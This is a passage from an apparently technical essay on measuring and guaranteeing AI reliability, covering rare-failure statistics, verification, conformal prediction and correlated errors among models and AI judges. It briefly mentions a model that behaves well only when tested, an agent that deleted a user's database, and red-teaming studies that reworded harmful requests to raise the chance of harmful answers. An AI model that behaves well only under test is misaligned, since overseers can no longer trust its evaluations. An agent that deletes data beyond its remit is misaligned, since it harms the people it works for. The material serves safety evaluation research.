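The assessor's confidence reaches 95% after about 830 tests, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three. An assessor who started out only 50% confident would need about 3,270 tests. The rule of three excludes failure rates that would have made the test results unlikely, whereas the Bayesian figure is the assessor's confidence that the system is good enough.

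Even with this method, extreme reliability claims require impractically long tests. An assessor who is already 90% confident that a system fails less than once in ten billion hours would still need about 830 million hours (95,000 years) without a failure to become 95% confident that it fails less than once in a billion hours. A test of realistic length would barely change the assessor's confidence, so the claim would rest almost entirely on the initial belief.

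That belief is especially hard to justify for a language model, because its design shows little about what it has learned. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues handle vague beliefs about language models in a related way, by using a set of plausible priors and reporting the range of results. Readers can then see how much the conclusion depends on the choice of prior.

### When the tests are not independent

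Suppose a company tests a support chatbot on 2,000 conversations and finds no failures. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.15%. But the conversations come in 100 groups of 20, and all the conversations within a group rely on the same retrieved document. If that document is accurate and clear, the chatbot may well pass all 20, so the last 19 provide less evidence of reliability than 19 conversations that relied on different documents would.

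Statisticians describe this with the *effective sample size*, the number of independent tests that would be equally informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Here $m$ is the size of each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group. With a correlation of 0.3, the 2,000 conversations are equivalent to 2,000/6.7, or about 300 independent tests, and the bound rises from 0.15% to 1%. If the results within each group always matched, the company would have only 100 independent tests and a bound of 3%.

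This adjustment is approximate when there are no failures. In one common statistical model of clustered failures, the same correlation gives a bound of about 0.5%. The company also can't estimate the correlation from its own results, because 2,000 successes contain no information about how failures would cluster. It would need evidence from an earlier test that included failures.

It is usually better to avoid the problem by testing more documents. By the same formula, the company would need 13,400 conversations in groups of 20 to get back to a bound of 0.15%. If each conversation used a different document, 2,000 would be enough, provided nothing else linked the conversations.

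### Looking for failures and estimating their rate

Zhao distinguishes two purposes of software testing. Testers who want to find faults choose difficult and suspicious cases, while those who want to estimate a failure rate need each kind of case to appear as often as it would in ordinary use. Zhao compares the first group to a driving instructor, who makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres that keep going wrong, and the second to an examiner, who wants to see how the learner drives under fairly normal conditions.

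Treating the failure rate in fault-finding tests as the failure rate in ordinary use can produce very misleading figures. Suppose a model fails on 20% of requests of one unusual kind and never fails on anything else. If these requests make up 1 in 1,000 of the total, the overall failure probability is 1 in 5,000, and 1,000 tests drawn from ordinary use have an 82% chance of showing no failures. A fault-finder who takes half of 1,000 tests from the unusual kind should see about 100 failures, but this 10% failure rate is 500 times the rate in ordinary use.

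*Importance sampling* corrects for the choice of tests. If a request $x$ has frequency $P(x)$ in ordinary use and $Q(x)$ in the test, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,O(x_i),$$

where $O(x_i)$ is again 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In the example, each unusual request gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The 100 failures then add up to 0.2, and dividing by 1,000 tests gives the correct figure of 1 in 5,000. The margin of error is now only about 9%, which would take hundreds of thousands of ordinary tests to achieve.

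The method can also badly underestimate the failure probability. Suppose that, unknown to the tester, the model also fails on 1 in 1,000 ordinary requests. The test includes only 500 ordinary requests, so there is a 61% chance that the model fails on none of them. The estimate would then still be about 1 in 5,000, while the real failure probability is six times higher. As Zhao points out, weighting can't make up for kinds of request that nobody tested.

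### The evidence from driverless cars

Driverless cars are a useful test of these ideas because people have measured both their mileage and their crashes. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the rule of three in *Driving to Safety* to calculate that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

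Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take much longer. Researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving if deaths occurred as often as they do with human drivers.

Less serious crashes are much more common, so researchers can study them sooner. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared the company's cars with human drivers in the peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. It covers trips up to January 2025 with nobody behind the wheel. The human figures came from the same areas and similar types of road. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer collisions with other vehicles in which an injury was reported (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag went off (76% to 98%).

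The precision of these figures depends mainly on the number of crashes. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 crashes over some distance and the driverless cars had 20. That is an 80% reduction, with a 95% interval of about 69% to 88%. With 10 expected crashes and 2 actual ones, the reduction would be the same, but the interval would run from 28% to 98%.

Fatal crashes are too rare for 56.7 million miles to support a firm conclusion. At the average human rate, that distance would produce about 0.6 deaths. Even if there had been no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would have been 5.3 per 100 million miles, about five times the human average.

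Waymo's results are strong evidence that its cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers where they operated, but they can't show how the cars would perform on icy roads in another city. Waymo also updated its software over this period, so the cars didn't drive all the miles with the same version. The figures for human drivers are partly estimates, because drivers don't report every minor crash to the police.

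### Forecasting the worst request

Developers of language models want to predict rare failures before millions of people use a model, but importance sampling requires some idea of where the failures are. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict them by extrapolating from the riskiest requests in a small test, even when none of those requests had produced a failure.

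Their method depends on the *elicitation probability* of a request, which is the chance that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A request can have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 and look perfectly safe when someone tries it once. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each request in the test set.
2. Convert each one to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$.
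3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to find the score of, say, the riskiest request in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Along the line, $-\ln p$ for the riskiest request shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

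Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has dropped by a third, from 6 to 4. If it drops by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, the forecast exponent is 2.67 for 10,000 requests and 1.78 for 100,000, a probability of 1.7%. A developer who saw no failures in the test would still have good reason to expect some in use.

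Jones and colleagues tested this on Anthropic models, using generated requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the riskiest ten.

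The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, but the large proportional errors mostly concerned tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. Most of the tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little computation, rather than the probability of any harmful answer. A smaller test counted answers containing a key term. In 75% of its cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

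The forecasts assume that people will send the same kinds of requests after release as in the test. Attackers break this assumption by changing their requests when the old ones stop working. The line also depends on only ten requests, so it is sensitive to which ones happen to be in the test. The researchers checked forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, but a popular model receives billions, which is far more than that.

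### Estimating the chance of a rare answer

Repeatedly sampling a model to measure how likely a prompt is to produce a failure takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent each of 313 harmful requests to several open models 10,000 times (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026). Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely token, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them over 10,000 random samples per request. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

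The researchers then used importance sampling to get similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They sampled answers from an altered version of the model that produced harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

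In one case, rewording a request with little change in meaning raised Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. This was the riskiest of 25 rewordings, so it isn't typical, but it shows that an estimate for one wording may not hold for another.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the riskiest of a new set of requests, and the forecasts were accurate. But this was easier than it sounds, because they randomly put 30% of the reworded requests in the test set and 70% in the "unseen" set. The forecast therefore covered only about twice as many requests as the test set, and different wordings of the same request could appear in both sets.

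Liu and colleagues use the unaltered model. Their method starts many answers at once and pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished answers into groups. It copies answers in sparsely filled groups and removes some from crowded ones. It divides each answer's weight equally among its copies, so ten copies of an answer with a weight of 0.01 get 0.001 each. The estimated probability of a harmful answer is the total weight of the harmful answers at the end. The average over many runs is correct however the method forms the groups, but good grouping makes a single run more accurate.

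The new method was tested on a small story-writing model that, given a particular opening, produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. Averaged over 40 runs, one version of the method came within 4% of this figure, while Angell and colleagues' older method was 35% too high. However, the 1-in-80,000 figure is based on only 13 toxic stories in about a million, so it is uncertain by more than 25%. The runs also varied so much that an average of 40 could easily be off by a quarter for the new method and by nearly half for the older one. The comparison therefore doesn't show that either method is more accurate. The spread between runs suggests that the new method needed about half as many samples as ordinary random testing, a modest improvement.

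The new method has a clearer advantage when someone changes the definition of a failure. Liu and colleagues first counted only very toxic stories as failures, then reused the same samples with a broader definition. Angell and colleagues' approach gave an estimate 58% too low, because it had concentrated on stories that met the original definition. The new method's estimates were off by 1% to 14%. This matters because companies often revise their rules on what counts as harmful.

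All of these estimates depend on automated judges, usually other learned systems. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, its false alarms will hide a real failure rate of one in a million. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as in its infancy.

### Using the model's internal numbers

To estimate how often a failure happens, sampling methods have to find at least one example of it, which may be impossible. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a program that turns any input into a scrambled 256-bit code. Although nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code, we can estimate that code's probability as 1 in $2^{256}$ by treating the codes as random. Wu and Hilton hope to use a model's internal numbers to make similar estimates for failures that no search would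 find, including those of a model that behaves well only when it is being tested.

Researchers tested methods for estimating how often random inputs would make a particular token a language model's top choice. They used very small models, with one to four layers. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4.3 billion inputs, were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

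One method for estimating how often a model produces a target token records the model's final activations for many inputs. It splits each input's activations into a part along a direction that favours the token and a remainder, then combines the first part from one input with the remainder from another. This can give more than four billion artificial combinations from 65,000 inputs, and the estimate is the share that produce the token. The method works only if the two parts vary independently.

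Wu and Hilton compared this with two forms of importance sampling that searched for inputs likely to produce the token. Both did better than the method based on activations, which did better than random testing.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a problem with that ranking. Importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest tokens and so estimated their probability as exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities, which removed the zeros, but a developer estimating an unknown risk couldn't do this. The activation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

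Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion event could be split into nine stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance once the previous one has happened. Their method starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats the process. Its estimates were less biased than those of the older activation method, but their errors varied more from token to token.

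The best method depends on whether underestimates are worse than overestimates. When both were penalized equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older activation method did better because it usually overestimated. That could suit someone checking for catastrophic failures, who would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a real danger. But both studies concern single tokens from tiny models, while a harmful answer from a large model may be hundreds of tokens long and have many possible wordings.

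## What can be guaranteed before deployment?

Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries, but some methods give mathematical guarantees about untried inputs. Formal verification proves that no input in a defined region can produce a forbidden output. Randomized smoothing certifies that a classifier's answer stays the same within a certain distance of an input. Conformal prediction limits how often a set of candidate answers leaves out the right one. Each guarantee depends on stated conditions, and it is often hard to know whether those conditions are met in use.

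### Proving a property for a whole range of inputs

Take a tiny network that receives a sensor reading $x$ and has two neurons. Each neuron does a simple calculation and replaces any negative result with zero, and the output is the difference between the two:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,x-1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,x-3), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2.$$

Suppose the output must stay above 0.5 for every reading between 2 and 4. Nobody can test every number in that range, so *bound propagation* calculates what the whole range becomes after each step. When $x$ is between 2 and 4, $h_1$ is between 1 and 3, and $h_2$ is between 0 and 1. The output is therefore between 1 − 1 = 0 and 3 − 0 = 3.

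This proves that the output never exceeds 3, but not that it stays above 0.5. The lower bound is too low because it combines the smallest $h_1$, at a reading of 2, with the largest $h_2$, at a reading of 4. Splitting the range at 3 gives tighter bounds. For readings from 2 to 3, $h_2$ is 0 and the output is between 1 and 2. For readings from 3 to 4, $h_1$ is between 2 and 3, $h_2$ is between 0 and 1, and the output is between 1 and 3. The output is therefore always at least 1, which proves the property.

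Large networks can need an enormous number of splits, so better tools also track how each neuron depends on the input. If the reading is $3 + e$, where $e$ is between −1 and 1, then $h_1$ is exactly $2 + e$, and $h_2$ lies between $0.5e$ and $0.5e + 0.5$. Subtracting $h_2$ from $h_1$ puts the output between $1.5 + 0.5e$ and $2 + 0.5e$, so it is between 1 and 2.5. This proves the property without any splitting.

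Bounds that are too wide are still safe to use because, as *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, if the widened range meets the requirement, the real network must too. However, the method may fail to prove that a network meets a requirement when it does. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, warns that very loose bounds can cause silly mistakes, though it says the approach works well in practice.

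### What verification tools can handle

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding an input that violates it.

The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winner proved all 18 properties set for that network, which concerned small changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image.

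How hard a network is to verify depends on its type as well as its size. Transformers, the family that includes today's language models, are harder to verify, partly because their attention mechanism multiplies varying quantities together, according to *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026). One of the competition's tests was to determine whether changing every pixel value by up to one level out of 255 could alter the answers of two small image transformers. Each had at most 76,000 parameters, roughly 2,000 times fewer than VGG-16. The winner proved that the answer couldn't change in 123 of 200 cases. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the test's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so the test would not reliably expose false proofs.

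Making a network resistant to small changes also reduces its accuracy. One of the competition's image classifiers, trained to be provably robust, was right on 84% of 10,000 test pictures. For 66% of the pictures, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer would stay correct after any change of up to 2 levels per pixel value. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8 levels, the figures were about 57% and 35%.

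Verification tools can themselves be faulty. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong or unsupported results from the competition's fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. The runner-up, built by its developers in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, had none. Rounding can also make results unreliable, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic. The organisers had to specify one version of the software that runs the networks, since a borderline counterexample might fail on another.

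### Proofs about language models

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) says that formal methods so far work only on small networks, though it predicts that they will become feasible for some properties of models with billions of parameters.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tried to certify the next token chosen by GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The certificates covered changes of up to 0.002 to the numbers that represent the text inside the model. The method certified 40% of 50 samples. A smaller safety factor raised this to 54%, but some of the certificates were false. The larger factor eliminated false certificates in every test, so confidence in it rests partly on experiment, as it does for the factor of three that the FAA used for engine disks.

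Changing these internal numbers by 0.002 is also very different from changing the wording, which replaces whole tokens. For this reason, *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* acknowledges that its proofs may have limited practical value for language.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by fixing the prompt and examining the possible responses. The tool builds a tree of responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and a separate checker marks each finished response as acceptable or not. If the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 90%, the unacceptable ones 4%, and the unexplored ones 6%, then the chance of an unacceptable response is certain to be between 4% and 10%. Further searching narrows this range.

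They applied this to private information, insecure code and toxic text, using five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The method identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as one based on random sampling, using no more computation. However, each result covers only one prompt and depends on the checker. Wadhwa and colleagues note that no complete formal definition of harmfulness exists.

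### Randomized smoothing

Verification has to follow an input through every layer of a network. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so it works with a network of any size or design.

The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, and returns the answer that the classifier gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer stays the same for any change to the image smaller than

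$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The chance that a noisy copy gets the most common answer is $p_A$, and $p_B$ is the chance for the runner-up. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.99 becomes 2.33 and 0.01 becomes −2.33. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$,

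$$R = 0.25 \times (2.326 + 2.326) = 1.16.$$

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. A change of size 1.16 could alter 1,000 pixel values by about 9 levels each.

The guarantee works because a small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies around it. The classifier still gives most copies the same answer as before, so the second most common answer can't become the most common.

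We can check the formula against the dog-and-bear classifier from earlier. Its photograph of a dog was exactly one brightness level per pixel away from a different answer. Over 10,000 pixels, that is a change of 100/255, or 0.39. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the classifier labels about 78% of noisy copies "dog", and the formula also gives a radius of 0.39. The attack that moved every pixel by 2 levels measures 0.78, so it correctly falls outside the certified radius.

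Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so it has to be estimated by running the classifier on noisy copies of the input. If 300 copies all get the same answer, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that $p_A$ is at least 0.99. The certificate is therefore probabilistic, and raising the confidence to 99.9% takes about 690 copies. Larger radii require far more copies. With the same noise, a radius of 2 requires a $p_A$ of 0.99997, which takes about 95,000 copies with identical answers to establish at 95% confidence.

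Adding more noise also increases the radius, but it hides more of the picture. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For a radius of 0.5, their best classifier was right on 67% of ordinary photographs and was both right and certified on 49%. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%.

This way of measuring change doesn't always match what people see. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that the usual form of smoothing protects equally in every direction. Sliding a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, but can change thousands of pixel values enough to put the image outside the certified region.

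Certificates for language models are at an early stage. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026), which studies changes not designed to cause failure, certified standard models on some tasks, but only to a limited extent.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction lets a model return several candidate answers instead of one, and limits how often the right answer is missing from the set. Suppose a developer wants it to be missing at most 10% of the time and has 999 questions with known answers, drawn from the same source as future questions. The method has three steps:

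1. Give the right answer to each question a score that is higher when the model considers the answer less likely, such as 1 minus the model's probability for it.
2. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold.
3. For each new question, return every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to use the score at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $N$ is the number of known cases and $\alpha$ is the error target. Here the position is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900.

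If the threshold is 0.85, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 15%. For the question about Australia's capital, a model might give Canberra 70%, Sydney 20% and Melbourne 10%, so the set would contain Canberra and Sydney.

The guarantee requires the new question and the 999 known ones to be *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of the 1,000 is equally likely. The score of the right answer to the new question is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate, but a poor model has to return larger sets to reach the same rate.

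The 90% is an average over both possible sets of known questions and new questions. For a single set of 999 known questions, the real rate would usually be between 88% and 92%.

An average guarantee can hide large differences between kinds of question. Suppose 80% of questions are easy, and the model's set of answers contains the right one 97% of the time for easy questions but only 62% of the time for hard ones. The overall rate is 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 62%, or 90%, so a 90% guarantee holds even though users with hard questions get much less reliable results. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) states that a finite amount of data cannot provide an exact guarantee for each prompt without strong assumptions. The developer may never have seen a particular prompt before, and so has no record of how often the model answers it correctly.

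The same example shows why the guarantee fails under distribution shift. If hard questions grow from 20% to 50% of the total, the overall rate falls to 79.5% and the error rate doubles, although the model and the threshold are unchanged.

Researchers have applied the method to language models with some success. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports sets that contained the correct next token 89.7% of the time and averaged 4.3 tokens. Sets from a simpler version of the method averaged 847 tokens, which would be too many to be useful in practice. But the 89.7% rate doesn't hold for whole answers. If misses were independent, all 20 sets in a 20-token answer would contain the correct token only 11% of the time.

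*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* tested factual claims about inventions and landmarks. The standard method met its target for the two topics combined but not for each separately. A version that adapts to the prompt came close to the target for each. Adapting in this way can reduce the differences between known groups, but results may still be poor for a group that nobody checked.

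### How these guarantees differ from a load rating

A load rating is also a conditional guarantee. A crane rated for 5 tonnes can lift that much on firm, level ground, in moderate wind, with its arm at a certain reach. Outside those conditions it may fall over.

The operator can check most of these conditions before each lift by weighing the load and measuring the wind. Weight also has a natural order, so a crane that can safely lift 5 tonnes can lift 4 under the same conditions. A photograph has no single quantity like weight that shows whether a classifier can handle it.

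Some networks come close to having a load rating. The competition included networks based on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They take five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and recommend a turn. Software can easily check whether each number is within the range that a proof covers.

A developer can calculate a certificate for each photograph as it arrives at an image classifier, but the certificate shows only that similar photographs would get the same answer. If the classifier labels a dog in the snow as a bear, the certificate may guarantee the same wrong label for every slightly altered copy.

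Conformal prediction is even less like a load rating. Its guarantee depends mainly on new questions being drawn in the same way as the calibration questions, which an operator cannot check by examining a single question. The operator has to compare many new questions with the old ones, and may notice a change only after the error rate has risen. An empty prediction set can sometimes serve as a warning, and *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets it as a sign that the input is too unusual to classify. But an unusual input can also produce a set with one confident, wrong answer.

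### Do the proofs concern the wrong property?

*A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning* (Heim, Wright and Shriver, 2025) separates failures caused by a lack of robustness from those caused by a lack of reliability. A proof of robustness gives little information about reliability. For example, a classifier that answers "dog" to every photograph is useless but perfectly robust, because no change to the input alters its answer.

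Many of the properties are narrow even as tests of robustness. In one of the competition's tests, the winner settled 99 of 100 problems about whether moving a camera, in some cases by only a hundredth of a millimetre, could change a classifier's answer. A robot's camera routinely moves much further. A proof about small changes to a prompt would not have protected Jason Lemkin's database either, because the agent deleted it without anyone tampering with its instructions.

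The objection is much weaker for components with a narrow job, because engineers can often write down what such a component must do. One of the competition's tests used networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part from sensor readings, much like the earlier crack calculations, except that the networks learned from data. Some properties required the estimate to fall within a certain range whenever the readings were within given limits, which is a real requirement of the job. Several tools settled all 62 problems, proving 45 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 17.

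For the collision-avoidance networks, the winner proved 139 of 186 properties and found counterexamples to the remaining 47. Engineers can use such counterexamples to correct a network before anyone relies on it. The proofs still assume that the sensor readings are right and that the engineers have specified the correct behaviour.

Text filters are harder to guarantee. The competition included small networks that sort sentences for a chatbot, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which the small network then classifies. The task in each problem was to determine whether the network would correctly classify every point in a region around a sentence and its rewordings. The winner settled all 1,080 problems, but found counterexamples in 662. Some of these counterexamples may not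 correspond to any real sentence. A proof covers only the small network, so it guarantees nothing about a new wording that the language model places outside the region.

Narrow guarantees are worth having where a component has a few measurable inputs and a requirement that someone can write down. A general-purpose assistant has neither, but developers can still prove properties of a small component that limits what the assistant may do.

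## Can a larger system tolerate an AI part that fails?

Engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts through redundancy, which means giving several parts, or *channels*, the same job so that it still gets done if one fails. If two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together only once in a million demands.

A *common-cause failure* breaks that calculation, as when debris from one engine disabled all three of the DC-10's hydraulic systems. If $p$ is each channel's failure probability and $\beta$ is the share of its failures that come from a cause affecting both channels, then

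$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \bigl((1-\beta)p\bigr)^2.$$

When $p$ is 1 in 1,000 and $\beta$ is 10%, the first term is 1 in 10,000 and the second is less than one in a million. The pair therefore fails about 100 times as often as it would if the channels failed independently. A third channel would hardly help if the shared causes disabled it too. Cutting the shared portion to 1% would reduce the pair's failure probability to about 1 in 91,000.

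Two copies of one program have the same faults, so redundant software needs different programs. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs produce.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether radar echoes justify launching an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. After each program passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared their results with a trusted program's.

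Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Students at both universities made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds numbers. Some students knew that three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 degrees, but forgot that the same is true at 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same errors.

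Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They blamed a "casual programming process" and conjectured that a stricter one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates. They added that the critics had counted identical faults without testing whether programs failed on the same inputs, which different faults can also cause. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used methods close to the critics' and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

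In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting among three programs reduced the average failure rate to 0.004%, about 17 times lower than for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001%, so anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk by a factor of roughly 40.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

AI coding agents make extra versions of a program much cheaper. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million random cases, two or more of these 48 failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

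The researchers then tried every possible trio. Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a trio. Of the 17,296 trios, 11,844 never failed, so the other 5,452 must have averaged about 416 failures each, close to the maximum of 429. That is roughly what would happen if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same inputs, because any two of them would outvote a correct third. A user who picked a trio at random would have about a two in three chance of getting one that never failed, and the acceptance tests wouldn't help the user choose, since every program had passed them.

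Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Rewriting those parts might therefore do more good than adding a fourth or fifth program.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested code from twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the average chance of a fully correct result from 88% to 91%. This gain was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and the share fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

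### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Language models from different companies also share errors when they answer questions directly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

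A majority vote can't correct an error that most of the models make. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote could not show which one.

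Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the highest accuracy possible for any system that selects one of several models' answers. All 67 models in the study got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could have scored above 94.8%. Because only 17 problems were missed by every model, the true share of such problems could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Chen also proved that the average correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine this limit, so a developer has to count the questions that every model gets wrong.

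The same problem affects forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the errors of human forecasters typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. Someone who consulted all three models would learn little more than someone who consulted one.

### Models that check other models

Developers often use a language model, or a panel of them, to judge another model's work. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two responses. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on 0.64% of cases if their errors were independent, but on about 4.8% with this correlation.

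The formula for effective sample size, used earlier for grouped test conversations, also works for judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.56} = 1.4.$$

The three strong judges provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Weaker models can add independence without adding accuracy. A panel of eleven strong and weak judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent ones, but its majority vote was right less often than that of the three strong judges (91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3%).

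*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent ones. On one set of questions, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, the judges were right only 91% of the time when all nine agreed. However, Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included questions on which people disagreed, so some of the judges' errors may be defensible.

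Mistakes in the reference answers can also make judges seem more alike, because accurate judges will all disagree with a wrong reference. If 2% of the references were wrong and the judges' real errors were independent, judges about as accurate as the three strong ones would still show a correlation of about 0.2. For the correlation to reach 0.56, nearly 5% of the references would have to be wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the references barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but those judges made many more errors of their own.

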